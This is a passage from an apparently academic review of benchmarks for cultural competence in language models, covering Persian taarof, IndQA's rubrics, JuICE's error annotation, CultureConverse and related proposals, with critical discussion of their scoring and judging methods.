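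Sadr and colleagues didn't ask their models to define taarof, so their results can't show how often a model that knew the definition still accepted the coffee. The nearest evidence is in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* by Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026). They wrote 315 questions in Persian about customs and superstitions and gave them to seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models averaged 76.7% on factual questions and 55.4% on multiple-choice questions about situations.

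The factual questions and the situation questions are about different things, so this result may not reflect a difference between knowing and applying. One factual question asks which fruit is a symbol of Yalda night (the pomegranate). One situation question is about a mother who won't let her feverish son eat melon, and answering it also requires a fact, though a more obscure one, which is that traditional Persian medicine classes melon as a "cold" food. A fairer comparison would test the same custom in both ways.

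The paired questions are more convincing. In one version, an elderly aunt comes into the room and everyone younger stands up. In the other, they greet her warmly from their seats. The model must judge whether they followed Persian tradition. Gemma 3 12B correctly answered yes for 92% of the scenes that followed a custom but correctly answered no for only 31% of those that broke one. Further training on Persian text seems to have made this bias toward yes worse. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 63% of the scenes that followed a custom and 73% of those that broke one, while Dorna2, the same model with this training, was right on 91% and 30%.

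These models are small, and the five tested on TaarofBench are old. Nobody seems to have published TaarofBench scores for newer models. *TARAZ* (2026) includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but it uses short-answer questions about Persian culture, so it tests knowledge rather than how a model replies in a social situation. Current models would very likely do better than GPT-4o did, particularly in Persian. It would be worth measuring how much better, which would take an afternoon because the scenes and code are public.

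### Whose expectations count

The expected behaviours come from written sources, including the Cultural Atlas website, which NormAd also draws on, and several studies of Persian politeness. Five native speakers with backgrounds in fields such as linguistics reviewed the scenes. The review can't have been very strict, because they accepted a scene in which a professor in Iran invites the class to a Thanksgiving dinner.

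A general rule from a handbook doesn't always fit the scene it is attached to. In one scene, an old man on his porch asks whether anyone would like some strawberries. The model, playing a child, says "yes, please" and is marked wrong because people should refuse at first. The handbook's sentence is about people in general, though Iranians may hold children to it too. The sources can also conflict. One warns that a guest who has had enough may need to say so firmly, yet in the chocolate scene the expected behaviour is to give in and accept the chocolate, even without meaning to eat it. The sources also differ on how many times to refuse. Sakhaeirad and colleagues describe a guest who refuses twice and accepts the third offer, while most of TaarofBench's expectations mention only an initial refusal.

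The native speakers' answers suggest that some of the benchmark's expectations are wrong, or at least disputed. The speakers agreed with one another 88.5% of the time but gave the expected reply only about 85% of the time. This is possible only if, in some scenes, most of them gave a reply that counts as a mistake. Those scenes would be the first to check, and a benchmark could accept more than one kind of reply to them. Eleven native speakers are too few to show how replies vary by age, region or class.

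Every scene also stops after one reply. The employee is supposed to decline the coffee before accepting it, but the boss never offers a second time, so a model that would never accept still gets the point. The thirsty visitor in Shiraz and the one who can't have caffeine may give the same first reply and differ only in later ones. Sadr and colleagues chose single turns because they make it clear which behaviour a score refers to. Longer exchanges would be harder to grade, since the right second reply depends on how the other person responded to the first.

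Branco and colleagues object that a benchmark about one politeness system is too narrow to assess how well a model fits a culture. They are right, since a model could score 100% on TaarofBench without knowing who wrote the *Shahnameh*. But the narrow focus also lets the benchmark include scenes as similar as the coffee and the employee's tea. Questions spread over all of Iranian life would rarely include two scenes close enough to compare.

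A more practical worry is that a model that has learned to turn down coffee in Tehran may also turn it down in Copenhagen, where the host will take the refusal literally. Sadr and colleagues could test this with their existing scenes. They could give the trained Llama the versions that don't mention Iran, or replace Iran with Denmark, and see whether it still declines.

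## IndQA and JuICE: grading open answers

TaarofBench's model judge only had to compare one line of dialogue with one expected behaviour. People also ask chatbots for stories, plans and advice, which run to several paragraphs and have many good answers. Test makers can list in advance what a good answer should contain, as OpenAI did for IndQA, a benchmark about India. They can also have local people mark the errors in a finished answer. A team from the Korean university KAIST, Google and Indonesia's Universitas Gadjah Mada did this for JuICE, then tested whether models could find the same errors.

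### Experts' criteria for IndQA

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Tamil, Odia and Hinglish, a conversational mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover ten areas, such as food, literature, law and ethics, and sport. The 261 Indian experts who wrote and reviewed them include a chess grandmaster, a Malayalam poet and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. For each question, they also supplied an English translation, an ideal answer and a rubric with points for each criterion, weighted by importance. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

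Suppose an expert asks, in Tamil, what the neighbours might conclude when a family stops drawing its kolam, the rice-flour pattern that many Tamil households make at the front door each morning. The rubric for this imaginary question could be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that there may have been a death in the family | 5 |
| Explains that a kolam marks the house as auspicious | 3 |
| Mentions an innocent reason, such as a trip | 2 |

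An answer that says the family has probably gone away earns 2 points out of 10, while one that mentions a death and explains why a house in mourning has no kolam earns 8. The question is thick, because it is about what a missing kolam means, but the grading is thin. The expert has already interpreted the absence, so the grading model only needs to read Tamil well enough to see whether the answer mentions a death.

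IndQA's rubrics can also include things to avoid, but only those the expert foresaw. If the answer ends by suggesting that the neighbours take round a box of sweets, which in India usually goes with good news, it still earns its 8 points.

These scores are hard to compare with quiz scores. A model can reach 40% with complete answers to 40% of the questions or with partial answers to nearly all of them. Most people in Odisha might struggle with a question written by a scholar of its temples, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows less than they do.

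### Progress on questions that older models failed

OpenAI tried each of the experts' questions on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of the models failed to answer acceptably. It warns that this filtering could disadvantage its own models against other companies' models and makes GPT-5's relative position hard to interpret.

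As in CulturalBench's pilot, the filter also distorts comparisons with models that weren't used in the filtering, which here include OpenAI's own later models. Suppose three models each answer half of the draft questions acceptably, and their failures are unrelated. If the makers keep only the questions that at least two of the three fail, each of the three will pass 25% of those. A later model that is no better will still pass 50%, so the score doubles without any progress. The effect is smaller when the models' errors overlap, but it still favours later models.

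OpenAI reports that its models have improved significantly on Indian languages over a couple of years but still have substantial room to improve. Some of that improvement may come from the filter, which used GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5 fully but GPT-5 only partly. Comparisons between models released after GPT-5 don't have this problem. Comparing scores between languages is still unsafe, as OpenAI says, because the questions differ from one language to another.

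IndQA has not become a common benchmark in India, and according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), neither has any other test of Indian languages. Sarvam AI reports results on IndiVibe, which records people's preferences between answers, while BharatGen uses two other benchmarks, so even the Indian models are difficult to compare with one another.

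### Explaining why an act is fitting

A model that says Michael was wrong to empty his plate in Egypt may have guessed. Vo and Koyejo (2025), in *CURE*, had ten models from 2024 and 2025 add an explanation of two to four sentences to judgments like this one. GPT-5 graded the explanations on four measures, each with its own set of situations:

| Measure | What the explanation has to do | Situations from | Range of scores (0 to 1) |
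|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | State the essential parts of the reference norm | NormAd | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | Give the norm of the particular religious, ethnic or regional group | SpecNorm, a new set | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | Explain what a symbol means in the culture | CASA | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | CultureBank | 0.30–0.81 |

The low coverage scores are probably due in part to NormAd's "neither" stories, in which the rule has nothing to do with the story. The models saw only the country and the story, so they couldn't have guessed the rule their explanation was supposed to state. If the sample contained the usual 30% or so of such stories, a model that explained all the others perfectly would have scored only about 0.70.

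Vo and Koyejo conclude that the four measures capture separate skills, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. But each measure uses different situations, which could also explain the differences. Scoring all four on the same situations would settle this. Vo and Koyejo also say that tests without explanations systematically overestimate cultural competence, but their results are mixed. When they counted each possible answer equally, models made better judgments with explanations than without (0.74 on average, against 0.67).

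To check GPT-5's grading, three trained annotators scored 400 of the responses. Their ratings correlated with GPT-5's at between 0.72 and 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The agreement is good, but the situations came from well over a hundred countries, so the annotators can't have known most of the customs from experience. For three of the four measures, the grading instructions also include the norm. The agreement therefore mainly shows that GPT-5 can tell whether an explanation matches a norm it has been given.

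A model judge's reliability seems to depend a lot on this kind of help. TaarofBench's judge was given the expected behaviour and nearly always agreed with people. CAB-Igbo's rubric asks graders whether an answer is "completely accurate and culturally specific" without saying what would be accurate, and Uzor and colleagues found that the model judge hardly agreed with the linguist on accuracy. In *CRISP* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol is given the norm, like TaarofBench's judge, and rates replies from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness. A judge can't get the same help with a story, because nobody can attach a norm to every sentence.

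### Raj, Tunde and Simba

Researchers can study free writing without any norms by looking at the words. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) gave six models prompts such as "Write a children's story about honesty for a Japanese kid in English," covering 35 topics and 193 nationalities. They also asked the models to explain 345 subjects, such as elections and inertia, to a person of each nationality.

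The texts differed more between nationalities than between repeated answers for the same nationality, so the nationality affected what the models wrote. Bhatt and Diaz then looked for words that were common in one nationality's texts and rare in the others'. GPT-3.5's stories for Indian children mentioned Raj, temples and peacocks, and its explanations of politics for Indians mentioned the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. Some of a model's knowledge of a country therefore appears in its writing even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

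The word lists can't show whether the model used the words well, and Bhatt and Diaz say they didn't check this. Such a check is needed because the list for Nigeria includes Simba and Zuri, Swahili names from East Africa, alongside Tunde, Kemi and Lagos. A program that counts African words would give the story credit for these names, but a parent in Lagos would find them out of place.

Bhatt and Diaz also compared the texts with two surveys of national values, to see whether countries with similar values got similar texts. The correlation was weakly positive for one survey and weakly negative for the other. They conclude that a model could reproduce every country's survey answers and still not write well for people there. This comparison is poor evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true, because they measured the similarity of texts by shared words. Norwegians and Swedes have similar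 values, but a competent writer would still use different names for their children and parliaments.

### What people in South Asia noticed in pictures

JuICE's way of sorting errors comes from *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI-generated images with 37 people in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India. Each participant wrote requests for images of scenes they knew well, such as Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. They commented on the results individually, then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers left "good" representation undefined so they could hear what the participants would complain about.

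They grouped the complaints under five headings, which the *JuICE* (2026) team adapted to text:

| Kind of error | Complaint about an image | Complaint about a text in JuICE |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong shape | An Indonesian university offers a degree that it doesn't have |
| Missingness | Scenes of Sri Lanka never include a beach, a post office or a railway station | A list of Indonesia's minority religions omits Catholicism and Confucianism |
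| Specificity | A sari looks northern Indian, not Marathi | "Religious activities" means Islamic recitation, as if all the students were Muslim |
| Coherence | Women at a press club, where women go to protest, are dressed for a picnic | An educational garden, otherwise all about farming, has people making traditional snacks |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard, as in Western stereotypes | The scent of jasmine is "typically a harbinger of peace" |

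The jasmine comes from a story set in Indonesia that features a grandfather. Jasmine does grow there and most people like the smell, so the sentence contains no factual error. But the story seems to be set among Javanese, who scatter jasmine at funerals, and many of them take a sudden scent of it as a sign that a spirit is near. An Indonesian reader will find the sentence eerie, though it was meant to be soothing.

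In another story, a character in Bangladesh goes to a coffee shop. Bangladesh has coffee shops, but a local reader would expect a *tong er dokan*, a roadside tea stall. The complaint would not apply if the character were, say, a consultant meeting a client in an expensive part of Dhaka.

JuICE treats cultural inaccuracy as a thin error and the four other cultural types as thick. It also counts simple language mistakes as thin and failures of tone as thick. The boundaries between types are not sharp. The coffee shop, for example, could reasonably count as incoherent or as missing the tea stall. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted most of the errors using the annotators' explanations. On a sample of 191, its agreement with a person (a kappa of 0.56) was about the same as the agreement between two people (0.59).

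### How the JuICE team marked 7,470 errors

Three models, including GPT-5 mini, wrote 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of advice, each up to about 400 words long. These responses are about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Another model corrected the grammar so that errors wouldn't distract the annotators.

The 44 annotators were native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country. In the first stage, two of them independently read each response, highlighted anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. In the second stage, each annotator checked the errors the other had marked, and both checked those the models had marked. An error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. After merging duplicates, the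 team had 7,470 errors, or about seven per response, and 40.5% of them were thick.

The models had found many of these errors. Thick errors made up 46.5% of what people found, 39.1% of what Gemini found and 24.0% of what GPT-5.1 found. The annotators also agreed with the models more often than with one another. Depending on the country and language, they accepted 84–93% of the errors that the models had marked and 64–87% of those that another person had marked. The rule of full agreement therefore removed a larger share of what people had found by themselves. The higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the models were better at finding errors, because a wrong fact or a misused word is easier to confirm than a problem with the feel of a scene.

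### Precision, recall and F1

With the marked errors as the reference, the team could test models as judges. A judge receives the request and the response, without any list of norms, and has to highlight the errors itself. It can fail by highlighting passages that are fine or by overlooking errors, so two numbers describe its work. Suppose a story has ten confirmed errors, and a judge highlights eight passages, four of which match an error. Then

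precision = correct marks / all marks = 4/8 = 0.50,

recall = errors found / all errors = 4/10 = 0.40.

F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.44.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a judge can't get a good F1 by highlighting only the clearest errors. If it highlighted only the clearest one, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.1, and its F1 would fall to 0.18.

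A mark matches a confirmed error if the words they share make up more than a fifth of all the words covered by either. If people marked five words and the judge highlighted the whole thirty-word sentence containing them, the share would be 5/30, which is too small to count as a match.

Here are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
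| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The best judge missed almost half of the confirmed errors, and more than half of the errors it marked did not match any confirmed error. Some of those unmatched marks may be correct. The *JuICE* team describes its set as conservative, and if both annotators overlooked a real error or one of them rejected it, a judge that finds it is marked wrong. Newer models may also do better.

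The top two judges are later versions of the two models that helped to mark the errors, so they may notice the same things as their predecessors. The team therefore repeated the test with only the errors that people had found. The highest recall was 0.48, by Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall dropped from 0.55 to 0.46. F1 was at most 0.26, but that figure is misleadingly low because judges lost precision when they correctly highlighted errors that only a model had found.

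Measuring accuracy would have made the judges look much better. In a second task, they said whether a sentence contained an error. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time, although it caught only 24% of the faulty sentences. Its precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 18% of the sentences were faulty, so a judge that approved every sentence would have been right about 82% of the time.

### Errors that judges overlook

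The six judges with the best F1 found 38–69% of the factual errors about a culture and a similar share of the plain language mistakes. They did worse on errors of specificity (28–47%) and connotation (25–55%), and worst on missing context (19–31%).

The method may explain part of that last result. Annotators can't highlight something that isn't there, so they have to mark a nearby passage. In a story about people watching football in a Seoul sports bar, the annotator highlighted the word "soda", because Koreans would be drinking beer with their fried chicken. A judge that noticed the missing beer but highlighted the description of the chicken would get no credit. Recall for missing context was also low when the judges assessed whole sentences (10–31%), but each omission still had to be assigned to one sentence. It would be fairer to ask the judge what a response lacks and have a person compare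 its answer with the annotators' explanation.

Scores for different countries are even harder to interpret. The average F1 of 14 judges was 0.21 on texts about the United States and 0.42 on Bengali texts about Bangladesh, but this does not show that the judges understand Bangladesh better. About 70% of the errors that people found in the American texts were thick, while 60% of those in the Bengali texts were simply language mistakes, which judges find more easily.

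### Checking the facts instead

*JuICE* also tests two methods from earlier work. One checks whether a response agrees with a documented custom. Of 210 responses, 98 passed, but these still contained an average of 6.1 confirmed errors each, compared with 8.6 in those that failed. One response that passed suggested that modern Korean bakeries put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream, a kind of dessert the Korean annotators had never come across. The model judge considered the truffles consistent with the documented custom that garlic bread in Korea is often sweet.

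The other method extracts the cultural claims in a text and looks each one up. From a sentence about a girl hurrying downstairs to breakfast, it would extract the claim that multi-storey houses are common in Bangladesh. With Wikipedia articles as evidence, F1 was 0.20. Nearly three quarters of the claims had no support there, often because Wikipedia doesn't cover such things, and the method flagged them all as errors. With Google Search, about a fifth of the claims lacked support and F1 was only 0.12, because people have written almost everything somewhere on the web.

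A fact-checker can't find language mistakes, so its F1 would be low even if it caught every false claim. More seriously, a text can misuse a true fact. One response explains *han*, a Korean word for a deep collective sorrow, in a passage on funerals. The search confirmed that *han* is a Korean concept of grief, but *han* refers to a much broader historical feeling than mourning for the dead, and Korean readers marked the passage as wrong. More than 2,100 sentences contained both a claim the search supported and an error the annotators had marked.

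### Telling the judge what to look for

Since judges miss thick errors, the team tried describing the error types to them. With definitions and some examples of each type, Gemma 4 31B's F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. It found more errors (recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39), but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, F1 fell slightly on average, although their recall for thick cultural errors rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

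So the descriptions led the judges to flag more text without making them much better at telling errors from good writing. That can still help a developer whose staff review every mark, because a reviewer can delete a false alarm but won't see an error the judge missed. It would do more harm than good for a developer who uses the judge's error count as a score.

The examples also affect which errors a judge finds. When Gemma received only examples of factual and plain language errors, its recall fell for four of the five thick types. Gemma must already have had the knowledge needed to find the extra thick errors it caught with the full set, much as 12 examples were enough to bring out a good deal of taarof in Llama 3. A definition of "connotation" can't supply what a model has never learned about jasmine.

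### Whose sense of what is wrong

JuICE adopted the five headings from the workshops in South Asia but not the discussions, which Qadri and colleagues considered important. In Pakistan, one participant objected that the generated images never showed a woman from modern society, while another thought they should represent the culture and not "a small minority of women". Someone else wanted to keep the stray cats and electricity poles that an ambassador would rather leave out. People changed their views as they listened, but some disagreements remained.

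Two annotators who read separately can't do this, and JuICE drops anything they disagree about because it requires full agreement. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant said people in Skardu celebrate Nauroz, the new year festival, for ten days, with contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. Another had never heard of anyone celebrating Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If JuICE covered Pakistan and these two had read the same story, the one from Skardu might have found a glaring mistake about the eggs, but JuICE would have dropped it unless the other took it on trust.

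The agreement that remains also comes from a narrow group. The team recruited mainly through universities and acknowledges that its annotators may notice what younger, better-educated people do. Twenty-eight of the 44 annotators were 24 or younger. Nine of the ten in Korea were women, and 13 of the 14 in Bangladesh were men. This could matter for jasmine, which Javanese brides also wear, because someone who has been to many weddings may find the scent less ominous than a student who knows it from ghost stories.

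More annotators would help, but people can't put some of what they know into words. When asked why an image was wrong, several of Qadri and colleagues' participants could only say that there was "a vibe" about it. IndQA's experts have to turn such knowledge into criteria, and JuICE's annotators have to give a reason for every mark. An older Indonesian might be sure that a funeral scene was wrong but unable to say why. JuICE had no older Indonesian annotators, since the only three annotators aged 45 or over were American.

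## Proposals for text-only tests of nuance

JuICE's annotators look for mistakes in a finished text. Other researchers want to test whether a model can follow people as they argue about a custom, break it or explain it to an outsider. Most of these proposals come from position papers, which argue for a test without building it.

### Whose Spanish counts

Zhou and colleagues want researchers to study exchanges in which people enforce or dispute a norm. Their example comes from the linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton's work with Latina high school students. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish, "¿Qué me ves?" ("What are you looking at?"). Patricia answers in English that Lupe shouldn't even talk to her in Spanish, because Lupe's Spanish "ain't all that".

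On a thin reading, Patricia is criticizing Lupe's Spanish. On Mendoza-Denton's reading, Lupe has used Spanish to assert that she is Mexican, and Patricia is rejecting that claim. The two are in rival gangs, but they agree that Spanish is a mark of being Mexican, and their fight over it strengthens that link.

A tester could give a model this exchange, mention the gangs, and ask what Patricia objects to and what both girls take for granted. A rubric would give points for identifying the claim she rejects and the assumption they share. In a second version, the girls could be cousins who tease each other every morning, and a model would lose points for again interpreting the exchange as a serious dispute about identity.

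Zhou and colleagues also suggest using comment threads from sites like Reddit as test material. Votes there show how readers judged a remark, and a user's "flair", a label beside their name, can show which group they identify with. A tester could hide the votes and ask the model which comment the community rejected. The answers would be easy to score, but people also vote down comments that are merely rude.

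*NormGenesis* (2025) partly implements this idea with model-written conversations in English, Korean and Chinese in which a speaker breaks a social norm and sometimes repairs the damage. In the Korean examples, people at work keep justifying themselves instead of apologizing. Labels on each turn record whether the speaker follows the norm. But a conversation written to illustrate a norm leaves little doubt about what the norm is, so the speakers have nothing to dispute.

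*Cultural Compass* (2026) uses a model to check chatbot replies against a list of norms. It separates norms that the user should follow with other people from norms for how the chatbot should speak to the user. A courteous reply that helps someone insult a mother-in-law would break the first kind of norm but not the second.

### More than one right answer

The Spanish exchange has one well-supported reading, but the "no" from the grandson who is home from Toronto may not. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record such disagreements and accept several answers, instead of treating the majority's view as the truth. They also recommend using real stories, designing scenarios with people from the community, and having social scientists help lead the work from the start. They don't give a sample item, but one might look like this:

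An Iranian grandmother tells a story about her own family. Her grandson turned down tea, she took this for good manners and poured it anyway, and he left the glass untouched. Twenty Iranians of different ages then say what his "no" meant and why they think so. Suppose 12 take it as courtesy and eight take it literally. The model has to estimate that split. If *p* is the share of people who choose each reading and *q* is the model's estimate, a simple score is

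score = 1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|.

A model that puts courtesy at 90% scores 0.7, and one that puts it at 60% scores 1. Scoring by majority vote would give both models full marks. The reasons matter too. They might show that the people who took him literally had mostly lived abroad, which a good answer would mention.

AlKhamissi and colleagues name only partial examples of such work. More than 400 people contributed to SEACrowd, a collection of data on Southeast Asian languages. FLEAD, a training method, learns each annotator's judgments separately so that minority views aren't lost through averaging. FLEAD is less useful when researchers know little about their annotators.

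### An email to the boss

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues against confining culture to a separate set of tests. Writing an email usually counts as a general skill, but in Korea an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, which tests based on English rarely check for. Korean grammar also marks the relationship between speaker and listener, so a chatbot that begins with the informal Korean for "Good question!" can sound wrong even if its answer is right. The paper quotes a Korean user who wrote informally to ChatGPT and felt a bit offended when it replied in the same way. The user had thought of it as an assistant and now supposed it would have to be more of a friend.

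One proposal is to add cultural checks to general benchmarks, in the style of CheckList, a method that tests language software with small, targeted cases. For example, a tester could have a model write a Korean email asking to move a meeting to Thursday. The ordinary checks would cover whether the email makes the request and gives the right day. The added checks would cover the greeting, the form of address and the verb endings. If the tester changes the recipient from a department head to a close friend, all three should change, but the day should not. A program could check most of the verb endings, but a person or a model would have to judge the greeting.

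Oh and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they cite a finding that Chinese and Japanese raters tend to choose the middle of a scale, while Americans readily give high scores. A model may therefore get lower ratings in Japan than in the United States even if it is equally good in both countries.

### The octopus and the newcomer

All of these tests start from a culture that the test makers know. In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury ask how a system should deal with a culture that is new to it, since no training set can cover every group of people. They extend a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.

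In the original version, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other person and they ask for help, it has nothing useful to say because it has never connected the words with the things they stand for.

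In the extended version, two pairs of friends use the cable, each with its own shared past, and the octopus learns to imitate both. Then another shipwreck leaves a newcomer on one island, who asks whether a friend has reached the other. The octopus has never seen these two talk. It could respond in four ways:

- It could say that the friend isn't there. A chatbot that did this would turn away everyone from an unfamiliar group.
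- It could answer in the style of the earlier pairs. The newcomer would soon wonder whether the shipwreck had affected the friend's mind. Saha and his co-authors compare this to models that make things up about less documented cultures.
- It could reconnect the cable at fixed intervals and listen. This resembles retraining a model on new cultural data, and it works only if newcomers happen to arrive on schedule.
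- It could notice that the messages follow a new pattern, keep the conversation going, reconnect the cable, learn quickly and then return.

Saha and colleagues favour the last strategy. The comparison is limited because the octopus succeeds by going undetected, whereas a good assistant would say it doesn't know how this family does things and ask. Saha and colleagues do want real systems to explain the gaps in their knowledge and learn what they need from the user in as few questions as possible.

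To test whether a model knows where customs vary, they use the question "Which side do people keep when driving?" About two thirds of countries drive on the right, so a model should be uncertain until it hears the name of a country. Entropy measures the uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

For shares of 2/3 and 1/3, *H* is 0.92. *H* should fall to 0 once the question names Kenya, where people drive on the left. In a demonstration with 25 questions, Llama 3.1 8B became more certain for 48% of them when the question named the United States or India, but for only 24% when it named Iran. On average, naming Iran made the model less certain.

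That result could also be a good sign. If a model gives American answers by default and has learned little about what Iranians do, it should become less certain when the prompt mentions Iran, but the measure counts this against it. The test also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't reveal.

Saha and colleagues leave open how to test whether a system asks the right questions. The recipe conversations in the later *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* come closest to such a test. A stricter test could use an invented community whose rules about gifts or meals no model could have read about, and count how many questions the model asks before its advice fits those rules.

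### CultureConverse: customs that the user doesn't mention

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test made up of conversations over several turns. It covers ten regions of East and Southeast Asia and 58 identities within them, such as Okinawans in Japan and Moro Muslims in the Philippines. Combining these identities with three age groups and two genders gives 348 imaginary users, who ask for help with food, family, ritual, money, home life, travel or health. The test has 14,610 conversations, half in English and half in a local language.

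GPT-5 mini plays the user and gradually reveals the circumstances. The model being tested sees only the chat. GPT-5 mini then judges the help using a hidden list of what good help would include and which taboos apply. It rates the help from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and records whether the model broke a taboo or safety rule.

In one conversation, a simulated user plays a Malaysian Chinese father who is arranging a tea ceremony at a hotel before his child's wedding and asks what to get in writing. The hidden list requires the model to identify that the ritual may conflict with the hotel's fire rules. In his third message, the father tells the model that it has missed fire safety and that he will bring incense. This gives away what the model was supposed to identify on its own, yet the judge gives the conversation 5 for helpfulness.

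In another, a young woman in Singapore has to fit the rites for the seventh day after a death around her night shifts. She soon asks for the plan as a printable page, then with a signature line, then as a PDF. Such requests are realistic, but they test formatting more than knowledge of mourning customs.

Here are the results for seven of the 18 models:

| Model | Average rating | Conversations with no breach |
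|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.28 | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.11 | 91.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 3.82 | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.56 | 75.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.51 | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.40 | 80.1% |
| Mistral Small | 3.25 | 68.4% |

GPT-5 mini, the judge, gave itself the highest rating. To check its judgment, Tan and colleagues had 42 people from the regions rate 1,250 conversations, with three people rating each one. The judge's ratings differed from the people's consensus by 0.58 points on average, while individual people differed from one another by 0.73. But a consensus of three varies less than one person's rating, and a fourth person would be expected to differ from the average of the three by about 0.59. So GPT-5 mini rates about as well as another person would, which is good enough for many purposes. However, the assistant had seen the hidden list in those 1,250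 conversations, so the check doesn't test whether the judge is biased towards its own answers over other companies'.

The ratings also seem to depend more on general helpfulness than on culture. GPT-5 mini's average rating as an assistant was 0.72 short of the maximum, and giving it the hidden list raised that rating by only 0.13. Adding cultural friction or taboos to the conversations lowered the models' ratings by only 0.04 to 0.08. Most of the gap between these models and a perfect score must therefore come from something other than unspoken customs. The share of conversations with no breach is probably a more useful measure of cultural skill, but a model can raise it by saying little. Llama 4 Maverick was the least helpful of the 18 models and still broke fewer rules than Gemini 3 Flash.

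### One story in 14 languages

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, presented at the language-technology conference EMNLP, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models for the moral of a story. Different readers can draw different morals from the same story. When Aesop's ant refuses to share food with the grasshopper, one reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have plenty should share.

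They chose one novel from each of 14 countries, took its plot summary from Wikipedia and had software translate it into all 14 languages. For each of the 196 texts, three people living in the matching country wrote a moral, which made 588 morals. Seven models wrote morals for the same texts. A program then converted each moral into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how similar the morals were, with 1 for identical meanings:

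| Who wrote the morals | Similarity to people's morals in the same language | Similarity to their own morals in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The first column shows that the morals these two models wrote were closer to people's morals than people's morals were to one another. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a typical answer is closer to most people's answers than those answers are to one another. The second column shows how much the models repeated themselves. For a Dutch detective novel, GPT-4o's moral mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. People's morals included "Even an old hand can make a mistake" and "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy".

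The variety that the models lack is probably mostly between individual readers, although Wu and Piper conclude that the models flatten cultural differences. The morals people gave were only about 0.01 more similar within a language than across languages, so two readers in Sweden disagreed almost as much as a Swede and a Korean. Even that small difference is uncertain, because the *p*-value is 0.054 in the main text and 0.005 in the appendix. To test for cultural sensitivity, Wu and Piper would need several morals from the same model in each language, to see whether its morals vary more between languages than within one.

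The instructions may also have made the models' morals more alike. The models were instructed to reflect values that are "important and widely accepted in your culture", while people only had to write the central lesson, so it isn't surprising that the models favoured common values such as security and kindness over power or pleasure.

In a separate survey, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, even when those people were from the readers' own country. A benchmark that scored morals by popularity would therefore reward the sameness that worries Wu and Piper. Comparing the whole range of answers, as in the example of the grandson's tea, would avoid this problem.

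### What writing carries and what it loses

Indirectness comes through well in writing, as the guest's "No, thank you" shows. Register, the degree of formality, may even be easier to test this way, because Korean, for example, marks it in verb endings. The jasmine in JuICE's Indonesian story is just as ominous in writing. Irony is harder to test because the reader can't hear the tone of voice. "What a generous portion" may be sincere or sarcastic, and the reader needs another clue, such as a mention that the plate holds only two olives.

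Text-only tests leave out most gesture, tone of voice and dress. Zhou and colleagues rely on the girls' posture, make-up and friendships, as well as their words, to interpret Patricia's answer. The transcript conveys some of Patricia's tone through a hissed "Tschhh" and capital letters, but only because someone chose to write them down.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using records that contain more of the setting. One example is the STAC corpus, which records people's conversation while they play a game, along with the state of the game and each player's actions. These data can show what a remark refers to in the game, but they can't supply the shared past of two old friends, for whom the name of a town may be a joke.

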